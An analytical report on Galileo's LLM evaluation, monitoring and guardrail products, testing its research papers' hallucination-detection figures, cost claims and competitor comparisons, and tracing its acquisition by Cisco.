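# Galileo's place in the market for LLM evaluation and AI reliability

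## What Galileo sells: evaluation, observability and guardrails

Galileo is an American software company whose products score, monitor and block the outputs of applications built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Vikram Chatterji, Yash Sheth and Atindriyo Sanyal founded it in 2021, after leading AI work at Google and Uber. Their October 2024 funding notice, *Announcing our Series B, Evaluation Intelligence Platform*, says Galileo had raised $68 million in total and names Twilio, Comcast, HP and ServiceTitan among its customers and partners. *Investing in Galileo, the Leading Gen AI Testing and Monitoring Platform*, written for Citi Ventures, an investor in that round, adds that buyers come from finance, media, consumer products and industry. Cisco completed its purchase of Galileo on 22 May 2026, according to AI Engineer, which runs a conference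 for developers.

The founders present Galileo as a solution to a problem they had faced at their previous employers. Nobody had good tools for measuring the quality of language AI, so companies paid people to read the outputs, which was slow and expensive.

### Three checks on one answer

Suppose an electronics retailer puts an agent on its website. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, usually by calling tools. This one has a tool that searches the company's documents and another that issues refunds. A customer asks how long she has to return a pair of headphones. The search tool fetches the returns policy, the software pastes it into the model's prompt, and the model writes a reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The policy gives her 30 days, but the agent tells her she has 60.

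Evaluation means scoring an AI system's outputs or actions against stated criteria. Before launch, the retailer's developers might run a few hundred questions through the agent and score each reply for context adherence, which is whether the supplied documents support the reply. If the test includes a question about returns, the 60-day reply fails and the developers learn of the fault.

Observability means recording each step a running system takes so that people can find and explain failures. The record of one run, called a trace, holds the question, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the reply. After the customer has read the reply, a developer can use the trace to tell whether the search tool fetched the wrong page or the model garbled the right one, two faults that need different fixes.

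A guardrail is a check that runs while the user waits for a reply and can block or change the reply before it is sent. It catches only the kinds of fault it has been set up to catch, so a guardrail that checks the wording of replies won't stop the agent from refunding the wrong order.

Galileo sold these functions as separate modules named Evaluate, Observe and Protect. Techzine counts more than twenty ready-made metrics in the product. The whole product depends on a single automatic scorer that separates good replies from bad ones.

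Ordinary software tests, which fix the input and compare the output with the expected output, don't work well for LLMs. Google Cloud's customer story *Galileo* points out that an LLM can give different outputs for the same input. A correct reply can also be worded in many ways. Language researchers have long used metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference answer. These metrics can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "You can return headphones within 30 days of delivery", an output that says 60 instead of 30 still matches eight of the nine words, while "Send them back any time in the first month" is a fair paraphrase that matches none.

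A more practical objection is that nobody can write a reference answer in advance for every question the public might ask. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023), the first of three Galileo research papers relevant here, left such metrics out of its comparison for this reason. Newer replacements such as the small trained scorer in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) still need a reference answer, though that scorer improves on word-counting.

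### From ChainPoll to Luna-2

Galileo's first solution was to have another LLM do the scoring, a technique called LLM-as-judge. ChainPoll sends the reply to a model, originally OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with a carefully written prompt to reason step by step and then state whether the reply contains a hallucination, meaning a statement that is false or that the supplied material does not support. The software repeats the request, typically five times, and the score is the share of "yes" verdicts, so four out of five gives 0.8. One version of the prompt checks whether the documents support the reply (ChainPoll-Adherence), and another checks whether the reply is true in general (ChainPoll-Correctness). The written reasoning also serves as an explanation for the user, though Friel and Sanyal concede that it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

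ChainPoll was tested on four datasets: questions about Covid-19 with retrieved passages, reading questions that require counting or arithmetic, trivia, and requests people had written for a chatbot. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. ChainPoll averaged 0.781, and the best rival method averaged 0.673. Much of ChainPoll's performance depends on the prompt. With a generic request to reason step by step, its score on the arithmetic questions fell from 0.794 to 0.537, barely better than guessing.

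Who decided which replies really were hallucinated? For the Covid-19 and trivia questions, GPT-4 alone did. Friel and Sanyal had found that it disagreed with their human annotators no more often than the annotators disagreed with each other, which is some reassurance, but they had made that comparison on the chatbot requests. On those requests ChainPoll scored 0.697, its lowest result of the four. (The rival methods also did badly there, so the set may simply be hard.)

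Calling a commercial model five times for each reply is slow and costs money, and the next method does not need those calls. Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024), in *Luna*, started with a version of DeBERTa that other researchers had trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another. DeBERTa is a 440-million-parameter model that reads text but does not write it. Belyi and colleagues trained this version further to estimate the probability that the documents support each token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply.

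Long documents do not fit into such a model at once, so the software cuts them into windows and pairs each window with the whole question and the whole reply. Every token then has one support probability per window. The software keeps the highest of these for each token, since support anywhere is enough. It then takes the lowest value across all the tokens, since one unsupported word can spoil a reply. In symbols, with *p*(*i*, *j*) for the support that window *i* gives token *j*:

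P(hallucination) = 1 − min over *j* of [ max over *i* of *p*(*i*, *j*) ]

Suppose the agent writes that returns close after 30 days and refunds take five. The token "30" gets a probability of 0.95 with the window that contains the returns policy, and "five" gets 0.90 with the window that contains the refund page. If no other token scores lower, the hallucination score is 0.10. If the agent had written "60" instead of "30", no window would have supported it. Its highest probability might have been 0.06, and the hallucination score would then have been 0.94. A cruder program that checked the whole reply against each window separately would have wrongly flagged the correct reply, because neither window supports all of it.

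Belyi and colleagues tested Luna on RAGTruth, a dataset that human experts labelled. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of Luna's flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real faults that Luna flags).

| Method on RAGTruth | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainPoll with GPT-3.5 | 54.8 | 40.6 | 46.7 |
| Plain prompt to GPT-3.5 | 37.1 | 92.3 | 52.9 |
| Plain prompt to GPT-4 Turbo | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 |
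| Luna | 52.7 | 86.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 |

ChainPoll, which Galileo had described as state of the art a year earlier, scored below a plain prompt to the same model. Luna did well for its size, especially since it had not been trained on this collection, but nearly half of its alarms were false. On the question-answering portion, which most resembles the retailer's agent, its precision was 37.8%, so about 62% of its alarms were false. Luna also generalized poorly to some subjects. A version trained without financial examples scored an AUROC of 0.64 on financial questions, and adding those examples raised the score to 0.82.

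*Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator built on a small general-purpose language model with 3 or 8 billion parameters. Each metric has its own small trained add-on (a LoRA adapter), so hundreds of metrics can share one copy of the model on one GPU. The model reads the question, the documents and the reply, then produces a single token, "true" or "false". The confidence score is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Most of the time saved comes from not generating written reasoning.

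On context adherence, the 3-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 0.95, against 0.96 for ChainPoll running on GPT-4.1 and 0.43 for the same small model without the training. The test set was Galileo's own, with about 4,400 supported replies and 600 unsupported ones, and Goel and colleagues do not state whether they calculated F1 for the supported or the unsupported group. If they used the supported group, a program that marked every reply "true" would score about 0.94. Three of the seven base models they tried, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama, have a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00, almost exactly what such a program would get. The trained 3-billion-parameter model does better, but on this reading its precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.96 would mean that it missed about half of the unsupported replies it is sold to catch.

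Galileo addresses weak accuracy by training its evaluators further on the buyer's own data. In the company blog post *Evals You Can Trust Without the Bill*, Palackel and Lacey say that an untuned small model will do worse than a leading LLM on a buyer's domain. Galileo's tool, Luna Studio, takes 300 to 500 labelled examples, uses about fifty to seed thousands of synthetic ones, and keeps the rest for testing. An LLM judge filters the synthetic examples, and Palackel and Lacey warn that the finished evaluator inherits that judge's errors.

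### Tests by outsiders

Galileo employees wrote all three papers. Outside researchers have tested similar evaluators, with less favorable results. In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana (2025) ran five detectors on six datasets. The detectors included Lynx, from Galileo's rival Patronus AI, and HHEM, from the search company Vectara, but no Galileo model. Most clearly beat chance on some datasets, but some barely beat it on others. Only an ordinary LLM judge and TLM, a wrapper around an LLM, were of much use on the arithmetic reading questions. Cleanlab makes TLM and also hosts the study's code, so TLM's strong results deserve some caution. Sardana also counted any incorrect reply as a hallucination, which puts models built only to check whether the source text supports a reply at a disadvantage.

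*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026), from Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, is more troubling for the whole approach. It compares hallucinations that arise naturally with ones a model was told to produce. A trained detector scored an F1 of 99.6% on the artificial kind and 66% to 69% on the natural kind. The paper also maps the examples using the same version of DeBERTa that Luna started from. The artificial hallucinations stood well apart from sound replies, while the natural ones were mixed in among them. Friel and Sanyal had suspected this problem in 2023, when they rejected the same artificial dataset because its fake answers averaged 66 characters and its genuine ones 14, so a detector could do fairly well by looking only at length. Luna Studio at least tests on a buyer's labelled examples and uses synthetic ones only for training.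 It is still unclear whether an evaluator trained on synthetic errors learns to find natural ones.

Chen and colleagues also found that a plain LLM judge was competitive with specialised detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) says both kinds of method "continue to struggle". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares cheap models with LLM judges, and its subtitle describes the cheap models as "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places". If different judges generally make the same mistakes, adding a second to check the first will help less than one might hope.

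An outsider who wanted to settle the matter for Luna-2 would need Galileo's cooperation, because Galileo's documentation restricts the model to its Enterprise tier.

### What it costs to check everything

The reason to use a small model, even if a large one judges about as well or better, is cost. In Palackel and Lacey's example, an agent produces 1,000 traces an hour, the buyer applies five metrics to each, and every judgement by GPT-4.1 costs five cents. That comes to $250 an hour, or $180,000 for a 30-day month.

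Scoring only 5% of the traces would reduce the cost to $9,000. If one trace in a thousand goes badly wrong, the month will contain about 720 such failures, and the sample will include about 36 of them. There is a 36% chance (0.95 to the twentieth power) that the sample misses all of the first twenty failures. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often an agent fails, but it does not work for a guardrail, which has to score a reply in order to block it.

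Five cents is a high price, though. Goel and colleagues' price table lists GPT-4.1 at $3.60 per thousand checks (their text gives $2.00), which would cut the monthly bill to about $13,000. Their checks averaged only 1,250 tokens, and an agent's trace can be much longer, which would raise the bill. At their price for Luna-2, one cent per thousand checks, the same month costs $36. Belyi and colleagues had found a similar gap with the older models. At ten queries a second, ChainPoll cost $75,168 a month and Luna cost $1,750. Small evaluators are therefore still much cheaper under quite different assumptions.

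These calculations leave out false alarms. If Luna-2 recognises 96% of supported replies, as its reported recall would imply on the reading above, it flags the other 4%. For the agent in this example, that means about 40 supported replies an hour, compared with one real failure. Somebody has to review the flagged replies or, if the check is a guardrail, about 40 customers an hour lose a correct answer. A buyer can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold for flagging replies, but the check will then miss more real failures.

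### Faithful to the wrong document

Suppose the retailer cut its returns period to 14 days in March but nobody deleted the old policy. The search tool fetches the old page, and the agent tells the customer that she has 30 days.

The document supports every word of this reply, so ChainPoll-Adherence, Luna and Luna-2 should all pass it, which is correct by their own standard. But the reply is false, and a customer who posts her headphones back on day 20 will not get a refund. Conversely, an agent that answered "14 days" with only the old page as its source would be right but would fail the check.

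Belyi and colleagues acknowledge that Luna is too small to carry much knowledge of the world and depends on the search step to supply good documents. Chen and colleagues likewise treat faithfulness to the documents as covering factual errors only "assuming accurate context". ChainPoll-Correctness is meant to measure whether an answer is true, but it relies on what the judging model learned in training. That may help with the capital of Peru, but it will not help with a change that one shop made to its returns policy in March.

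Once a customer had complained, a trace would let a developer find the stale page quickly. To catch the error earlier, the retailer needs a traditional test, a question with a reference answer written by an employee who knows the current policy. That employee also needs to update the answer whenever the policy changes.

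## How Galileo compares with its competitors

*6 Best LangSmith Alternatives in 2026*, an article by Wells on Galileo's own site, calls Galileo the "only platform natively combining observability, eval, and runtime intervention". A table in the article lists Galileo as having both runtime intervention, its name for guardrails, and "proprietary eval models", which are evaluators that a company has trained itself. The table lists Arize AI, Langfuse, Braintrust, MLflow and Weights & Biases' Weave as having neither. Wells says LangSmith also lacks both.

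The table wrongly implies that a retailer had only one vendor to choose from if it wanted to stop the 60-day reply rather than just find it in a trace afterwards. It omits two well-known competitors, Arthur and Patronus AI, and including either would have removed Galileo's advantage in one of those rows. Some of the crosses are also wrong.

| Company | Main buyer | Open-source offering | Own evaluator models | Guardrails | Owner |
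|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | Large companies with many AI applications | None for the main product | Luna-2 | Yes, on the Enterprise tier | Cisco |
| Arize AI | Companies running LLMs beside older machine-learning systems | Phoenix | No, relies on LLM judges | Yes, through another company's hub | Dynatrace |
| Weights & Biases | Teams that already track model training with it | Weave's client library | Own-brand scorers | Yes | CoreWeave |
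| LangSmith | Teams building with LangChain | None, though the LangChain framework is open | No | None built in | LangChain |
| Arthur | Companies running both LLMs and older models | Arthur Engine | Mix of fixed rules and model-based checks | Yes | Arthur |
| Patronus AI | Regulated industries | Lynx | Lynx and GLIDER | Not a main product | Patronus AI |

### Arize and Weave do have guardrails

Jason Lopatecki and Aparna Dhinakaran founded Arize in 2020. The company sells a hosted product, Arize AX, and gives away Phoenix, which developers can run on their own machines. Wells describes Arize as "observation and analysis only".

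By July 2025, Arize's *Guardrails* documentation described checks that run on a user's message or a model's reply. If either fails a check, the software can block it, send a stock answer or have the model try again.

One of these guards compares each message with a small set of known bad ones. It converts the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and steps in if the message lies within a set distance of any bad example. Arize tested it on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to break its rules. The guard stopped 86% of 656 jailbreaks, but it also stopped 14% of 2,000 harmless prompts. Those harmless prompts were role-playing requests that resembled jailbreaks, so ordinary customers would presumably trigger it less often. The guard's bad examples came from the same public collection as the test, which probably inflated the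 86% figure. A second guard uses an LLM judge to check a reply against the retrieved documents, which is the check the headphone retailer needed.

Galileo could try to defend the cross by pointing to the word "natively", because Arize distributes its guards through a hub owned by another company, Guardrails AI, and the customer's developers have to wire them in. Arize also doesn't seem to have given them much attention. In July 2025 it listed four kinds of guard and marked two of them "coming soon". A year later it listed only two kinds and had dropped the promised ones. A buyer might well prefer Galileo's guardrails for these reasons, but Wells claimed that Arize had none.

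The evidence is clearer for Weave, which extends Weights & Biases' well-known software for tracking model-training experiments to applications built on LLMs. Weave includes guardrails, although Wells calls it "purely observational and eval-focused". Weights & Biases' *Introducing Weave Guardrails*, online by October 2025, includes sample code that sends a model's output to a toxicity scorer and returns a refusal if the output fails. By March 2026, the company's product documentation described guardrails that run before a reply reaches the user and can block or change it. Arize, a competitor, also lists guardrails among Weave's strengths in *7 best AI agent evaluation platforms compared for 2026* (2026).

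Weave's cross for evaluator models is doubtful too, since Weights & Biases ships a collection of specialised scorers under its own brand. (A company can put its name on a scorer without having trained the model inside it, so this cross may be defensible.)

Galileo's articles also contradict each other. One gives Weave a cross for running on a customer's own servers, but *7 Best LLM Eval Platforms Compared* (Wells, 25 February 2026) mentions Weave's "self-managed options". One article lists Phoenix under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the other lists it under the Elastic License 2.0. Arize's own comparison confirms the Elastic licence, which forbids selling Phoenix as a managed service.

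### Rivals without guardrails

Other crosses are accurate. LangSmith comes from LangChain, which also publishes an open-source framework for building LLM applications. LangSmith records what those applications do and scores them with human reviewers, code, LLM judges or side-by-side comparisons. Arize describes its live features as evaluators, alerts and automation rules, which work on recorded runs. Developers can add a blocking step to their application, but they have to build that guardrail themselves, and LangSmith only records it. LangSmith is closed-source, and customers need an Enterprise contract to run it privately.

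Langfuse, an open-source product, says in *Galileo AI Alternative?* that Galileo has built-in real-time guardrails and that Langfuse has none because it stays out of "the critical path" by design. The critical path consists of the steps a reply must pass through before the user sees it. Staying out of it makes engineering sense because a company loses some records if a recording tool breaks, whereas a broken guardrail can stop every reply or let every bad one through. According to Arize, Braintrust likewise scores live traffic only after logging it, so that scoring does not slow the application down.

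A cross in Wells's table can therefore mean that a company failed to build a feature or chose not to. A retailer whose agent issues refunds probably wants the guardrail anyway, but a company whose agent drafts notes for its own staff may be better off without one.

### The two missing competitors

Arthur sells monitoring for older machine-learning models as well as for LLMs. It marketed Arthur Shield, since renamed Arthur Engine, as "the first firewall for LLMs", with rules that check in real time for leaked personal data, hallucinations, toxic language and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). In *Arthur Engine is like a fire alarm for your AI models*, Gülen (2025) reported the launch of the open-source version on 31 March 2025 and listed real-time guardrails among its features. By June 2026 Arthur was advertising those guardrails together with "continuous evaluations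 and observability", a combination that Galileo claimed only it offered.

Arthur and Galileo also differ in how they limit the cost of checking everything. Arthur advises customers to use simple pattern-matching on incoming prompts, since those checks run before every call, and to save slower model-based checks for replies that need them. Galileo aims to make the model-based check cheap enough to run every time. Pattern-matching can catch a credit card number, but not a reply that gives customers 60 days to return an item when the policy allows 30.

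Patronus also has its own evaluator models. Wells's February article credits it with two "proprietary evaluation models", Lynx and GLIDER. Lynx, which comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, is built to detect hallucinations and explains its verdicts. GLIDER, with 3.8 billion parameters, is a general-purpose judge that highlights the words behind its score. Wells even lists among Patronus's strengths that its specialised detectors beat general LLM judges, and Galileo makes the same argument for Luna-2.

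Patronus has released Lynx openly, so outsiders such as Sardana can test it. But Patronus is not a full counterexample to the "only platform" claim. Wells describes it as a company that specialises in evaluation and sells test datasets, such as FinanceBench for financial questions, rather than offering general observability.

Arthur and Weights & Biases both offered observability, evaluation and guardrails before 2026, so the claim is false unless "natively" means something much narrower than most buyers would assume.

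Galileo could make a more modest claim with better support. It trains small evaluators, tunes them on a buyer's examples, and uses the same evaluator for tests before launch and guardrails afterwards, and none of the five rivals in the table above clearly offers all of this. Each guardrail rule combines a metric, an operator and a target value. The retailer might, for example, block any reply whose context adherence falls below 0.5. Galileo's full sequence requires an Enterprise contract, while a retailer with capable engineers can download Arthur Engine for free.

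### Rankings written by sellers

Arize leaves Galileo out of its platform comparisons. The 2025 version covered five platforms that Arize said "lead in adoption and market share", two of which were its own. The 2026 version covers seven, again including two from Arize, and still omits Galileo even though Cisco had bought it by then. Neither version gives adoption figures, so a reader can't tell whether Galileo's market share was too small or Arize didn't want to advertise a direct competitor.

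Each company also chooses which features to compare, so its table can favor its own product even if every entry is accurate. Galileo's table has rows for guardrails and proprietary evaluators. Arize's main tables have no column for guardrails but have one for whether a product can judge the whole sequence of an agent's actions, a capability Arize promotes heavily. Langfuse puts open source in the first row.

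The standards can also vary within a single row. Wells gives Braintrust a warning sign because only Enterprise customers can host it themselves. Galileo gets a tick, even though Langfuse says it has the same restriction.

Some of Langfuse's claims are also doubtful. It says that Galileo has no view for following an agent's steps, but Wells describes an "Agent Graph" that does this, so one of them is wrong or out of date. These products change quickly, and descriptions of them soon become outdated. In 2025 Arize wrote that Langfuse had no annotation queues (lists of traces awaiting human review), but in 2026 it wrote that Langfuse had them. However, Langfuse invites readers to send corrections, and Arize discloses that it is a vendor and advises readers to test products on their own applications.

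The articles are most believable where a seller credits a competitor, since it gains nothing by doing so. Langfuse acknowledges that Galileo's guardrails are special, and Arize credits Weave with guardrails. A seller's praise for its own product deserves much less weight. None of the articles reports a test in which the competing products scored the same traces, so they can't show which product catches more errors.

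Wells also says that recognition from the research firms Gartner and Forrester "validates enterprise readiness". Galileo was listed in a Gartner Market Guide and a Forrester Landscape, which describe a market and list companies in it without scoring them against each other. A listing shows that analysts consider Galileo a real participant in this market, which is useful to know about a young company, but it doesn't show that the product works.

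### Larger companies buy the tools

In February 2026, Wells listed the sale of Weights & Biases as a weakness. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had completed the purchase in May 2025 for about $1.7 billion, and Wells warned of "uncertainty around product direction and pricing". The article advised buyers to ask for commitments about the product's future before relying on it, advice that also applied to Galileo less than ten weeks later.

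Cisco announced in April 2026 that it intended to buy Galileo and add it to Splunk, its business for monitoring software and computer systems. The companies did not disclose the price, according to TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability*. Cisco expected to complete the purchase in its fiscal fourth quarter, between 25 April and 25 July, and completed it on 22 May.

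Dynatrace (2026), a competitor of Splunk, then agreed on 13 August to buy Arize for $915 million, with about $815 million in cash and the rest in share awards for Arize employees who joined Dynatrace. The price was about seven times the $131 million that Arize had raised, by Wells's count. On 2 October, Daws (2026) reported in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* that the purchase was complete. Lopatecki still runs the Arize team and reports to Dynatrace's chief executive.

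Dynatrace's announcement makes a similar claim for Arize, calling it the only platform that is both "OSS-native" (rooted in open-source software) and able to work with every major AI framework and model provider. Langfuse would presumably dispute this.

Smaller deals have followed the same pattern. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, bought Traceloop, and the data company Snowflake bought Observe. ClickHouse bought Langfuse, which runs on ClickHouse's database. Arthur was still selling under its own name in July 2026, and LangChain still owned LangSmith in August. Patronus was a separate company when Wells described it in February.

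In 2024, a buyer comparing Galileo and Arize was choosing between two start-ups with different features. By late 2026, the same buyer is also choosing between Splunk and Dynatrace, a choice that large companies have often made years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Galileo inside Splunk

Splunk includes all three of Galileo's functions. Lin's *Splunk Observability + Galileo* describes a library of ready-made and custom evaluations, a view that shows the quality and cost of every agent, tool call and handoff, and guardrails that block a prompt or reply in under 200 milliseconds. Luna-2 does the scoring. Cisco first said this technology would strengthen an existing feature, AI Agent Monitoring, but by its Cisco Live conference it was presenting the combination as Splunk Agent Observability.

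It is less clear how much of this customers could use immediately. In *Splunk Observability at Cisco Live*, Hilts marks several other announcements as generally available or "alpha" but gives no status for this one, and according to a notice, many of the features are still in development. By August 2026 Splunk had a product page for guardrails that stop sensitive data from leaving in a prompt, a reply or a tool call. According to the page, a company can also set its rules once for all its agents, which would help when different teams write them.

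Combining agent evaluation with infrastructure monitoring can help a company find out why an agent failed. Suppose a retailer's agent starts giving vague answers about returns. Galileo's trace shows that the search tool returned nothing, but not that the server holding the documents had run out of memory, which is the sort of thing Splunk records. Dynatrace makes the same argument for buying Arize. It says that one team evaluates the agent and another runs the machines beneath it, so neither can see the whole path from the prompt to the hardware when an answer goes wrong.

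Customers seem to want to monitor AI on the same platform as their other systems, though not overwhelmingly. In a late 2025 survey of 400 IT professionals and developers by the research firm Omdia, 49% rated this as important, according to TechTarget's *Dynatrace acquires Arize for AI agent development*. Only basic measures such as accuracy, delay and cost rated higher, at 53%. Omdia and TechTarget belong to the same parent company, but neither sells monitoring software.

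Steve Koelpin, who works on AI observability at a Fortune 50 company, was more guarded about the Cisco deal. He asked whether Galileo would become part of the way people already use Splunk or "another pane of glass nobody wants to manage", and told TechTarget that every large company already has too many dashboards. Hilts seems aware of this complaint, and writes that observability now needs "more than another dashboard". Showing Galileo's scores in Splunk is the easy part of addressing Koelpin's concern. An engineer who gets an alert should also be able to trace a bad score to its cause without opening a second product, and Cisco's announcements do not yet show that this will be possible.

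Even a perfect merger would not settle who should act on the alert. Torsten Volk, an analyst at Omdia, told TechTarget that IT operators are mostly responsible for catching AI failures and "do not know where to even begin". An operator knows how to handle a server that has run out of memory, but a drop in context adherence may require changing the agent's prompt, which is usually another team's job.

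## What Galileo means by trustworthy and reliable AI

Cisco presents Galileo as a way to close what it calls the "AI trust gap". Lin, writing for Splunk, uses the phrase for companies that need AI agents but lack the confidence, governance and guardrails to rely on them. Galileo had been making a similar argument since well before Cisco bought it:

1. Generative AI behaves unpredictably.
2. Companies have no good way to measure its quality.
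3. This keeps their AI projects out of production, meaning use by real customers or staff.
4. Automatic measurement therefore makes AI trustworthy.

These claims get weaker down the list, and the last one doesn't follow from the others.

### From measurement to trust

In October 2024, Chatterji and colleagues called Galileo's product an "Evaluation Intelligence Platform" and said it solved "AI's measurement problem". By this they meant that language AI lacked good metrics, each use needed its own, and existing methods couldn't keep up with live traffic.

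The company then moved on to reliability. It launched a platform for "always-on agent evaluations" (APMdigest, *Galileo Announces Free Agent Reliability Platform*), and its website adopted the slogan "Making AI Reliable". In April 2026 Cisco said Galileo was built to solve "one of the hardest and most consequential problems in AI: Trust". By September the general manager of Splunk was telling its annual conference "We have reimagined Splunk so you can trust AI" (Whiting 2026, *5 Key Takeaways From Splunk .Conf26*). The biggest barrier to adopting agents "isn't capability – it's confidence", according to *Cisco enhances Splunk to deliver trusted AI at scale* (Gibson 2026).

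Galileo's product has changed much less than its wording. It still scores, records and blocks outputs, as it did in 2024, but the company now promises more. Software can produce a measurement by itself, but it can only help with reliability, because the customer's developers have to fix the agent. Trust is an attitude of the people who rely on the agent, and it can rise while the agent stays as bad as it was. The headphone retailer might see good scores on a dashboard and launch an agent that still gives customers 60 days, which would close the trust gap but leave the customers worse off. Neither Chatterji and colleagues nor Lin names a failure rate below which an agent would count as trustworthy.

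### What keeps AI projects out of production

Nobody in this market disputes that LLMs are unpredictable, in that they can give different answers to the same question. But making an agent predictable would not make it correct, since it could give every customer the same wrong answer, such as "60 days".

Splunk's marketing shows the same confusion, treating consistency as enough to make an evaluator trustworthy. *Eval-G1 evaluation models*, the product page for Splunk's newest evaluators, says that the same input always gets the same score, "which is what makes a model trustworthy as an evaluator". But an evaluator could meet that standard and still give the same wrong score every time. Repeatable scores help a developer compare two versions of an agent, but someone still has to check the scores against correct labels. *Test evaluators*, part of Splunk's technical documentation, is more careful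 and tells customers to try an evaluator on labelled examples before they deploy it.

The complaint that companies can't measure quality is outdated, because several of Galileo's rivals now sell tools to measure it. Companies still need custom measures, and Galileo has changed its position on how to provide them. In 2024 it said its evaluators would "work out-of-the-box, requiring no ground truth data" (answers known to be right). Palackel and Lacey later conceded that a small evaluator needs training on the buyer's own data.

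Sources disagree on how much data is needed. Bronsdon's *Introducing Luna-2* says fewer than 50 labelled examples are often enough, while Galileo's documentation says about 4,000. Goel and colleagues give 2,000 to 5,000 in one passage and 30,000 to 100,000 in another. Some of this gap comes from counting different things, since a few dozen human labels can be used to generate thousands of synthetic examples. A buyer should ask how many examples people labelled, and how many of those the vendor kept back for testing.

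There is little evidence that poor measurement keeps projects out of production. Chatterji and colleagues write of a "POC graveyard" of abandoned proofs of concept, and Bronsdon says that doubts about trust and reliability are holding back many AI projects, but neither cites a survey. In *LLMOps Insights*, Galileo's own summary of a conference panel, Bronsdon also lists data privacy, regulation and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems as obstacles, and says that adoption depends on expertise and a clear use case. Guardrails can help with privacy, but evaluators don't connect AI to existing systems.

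Galileo's *Enough Strategy, Let's Build* summarizes a panel of speakers from Google, Chegg and Procter & Gamble. They advised that if a team can't evaluate a project's effectiveness, the project is too broad and the team should pick a smaller one.

### A million answers

In *The Tokenomics of Trust*, Lacey argues that a company that buys automatic measurement shouldn't check only a sample of an agent's work. To prove that every run did what it was supposed to do, the company has to score them all: "Score everything and you can prove it."

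In a hypothetical example, an agent gives a million answers, 1% of them bad, and the checker is right 95% of the time on both good and bad answers.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Good answers | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All answers | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 alarms, about 16%, are correct. Good answers outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the good ones produces most of the alarms.

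This checker is still useful for finding answers that a person should read. Bad answers are 16 times as common in the flagged set as in ordinary traffic, and the set is 94% smaller than the full million. As a guardrail, though, the checker withholds good answers from 49,500 customers to stop 9,500 bad ones. That may be acceptable for Bronsdon's example of an agent about to transfer $10 million, where a false alarm means a phone call. It is harder to justify for questions about headphones. Half of the checker's alarms would be right only if it flagged fewer than one in a hundred good answers while still catching 95% of the bad ones.

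Bronsdon also advertises running 10 to 20 metrics at once. If ten metrics each wrongly and independently flagged 5% of good answers, about 40% of good answers would be flagged by at least one. Real metrics tend to wrongly flag the same answers, so the true figure would be lower, but each extra metric can still add false flags.

In this example, careful human readers would estimate the failure rate more accurately from a 1% sample than the checker does by scoring every answer. The checker flags 5.9% of answers when only 1% are bad, while people reading a random 10,000 answers would usually put the rate between 0.8% and 1.2%. Scoring every answer removes sampling error but not the checker's own mistakes. This counts against Lacey's claim, also made in support of scoring everything, that a 10% sample is "too noisy to trust" for tracking quality over time.

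A statistician can correct for those mistakes if the checker's error rates are known:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, that is (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), which gives the correct 1%. However, the result is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the checker actually flags 5.5% of good answers and the company believes it flags 5%, the formula gives about 1.6%. A test on 400 good answers, roughly the size of the labelled sets that Luna Studio asks for, would measure a 5% false-alarm rate only to within about two percentage points. *Our Own Jev* (2026), a paper from outside Galileo on similar one-step evaluators, likewise reports that its 111-item test could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

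Lacey's claim about sudden changes is better supported. If a new prompt doubled the number of bad answers, the share flagged would rise from 5.9% to 6.8%, which is easy to detect in a million answers. But the company would have to assume that the checker makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new answers as on the old.

*RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency. The paper calls its judge, a model far larger than the assistant, "a second opinion, not an oracle". The agency's team uses total scores to guide its decisions, but a person must confirm a single verdict before anyone edits the assistant's documents because of it.

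### Which advertised figures hold up

The claim that small evaluators cut costs by up to 97% has the best support. Belyi and colleagues reported that figure for the first Luna in a comparison with GPT-3.5. The baseline has since changed, with Bronsdon using 97% for Luna-2 against GPT-4 and Lacey using it against "frontier models" in general. By the prices in Galileo's documentation, Luna-2 costs 97% less than GPT-4o mini and over 99% less than GPT-4o, so "up to 97%" understates the savings.

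Outside evidence shows a similar saving. *Our Own Jev* reports replacing a planned LLM-judge run over 148,000 coding records, which would have cost $1,000, with about seven hours on a GPU. At $3 an hour, the GPU time would cost about $21, or 98% less.

The saving applies to each check, not to a company's whole bill. Splunk says that teams using a large judge usually sample 1% to 5% of their traffic. If a team that sampled 5% starts checking everything at 98% less per check, its bill will fall by 60%. A team that sampled 1% will pay twice as much as before, though it will be checking all of its traffic.

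Blocking in under 200 milliseconds is possible under the right conditions. Galileo's documentation gives these times for the 3-billion-parameter Luna-2:

| Graphics processor | 2,000 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15 ms | 141 ms | 2.8 s |
| L40S | 91 ms | 491 ms | 8.1 s |
| A100 | 85 ms | 750 ms | 12.5 s |

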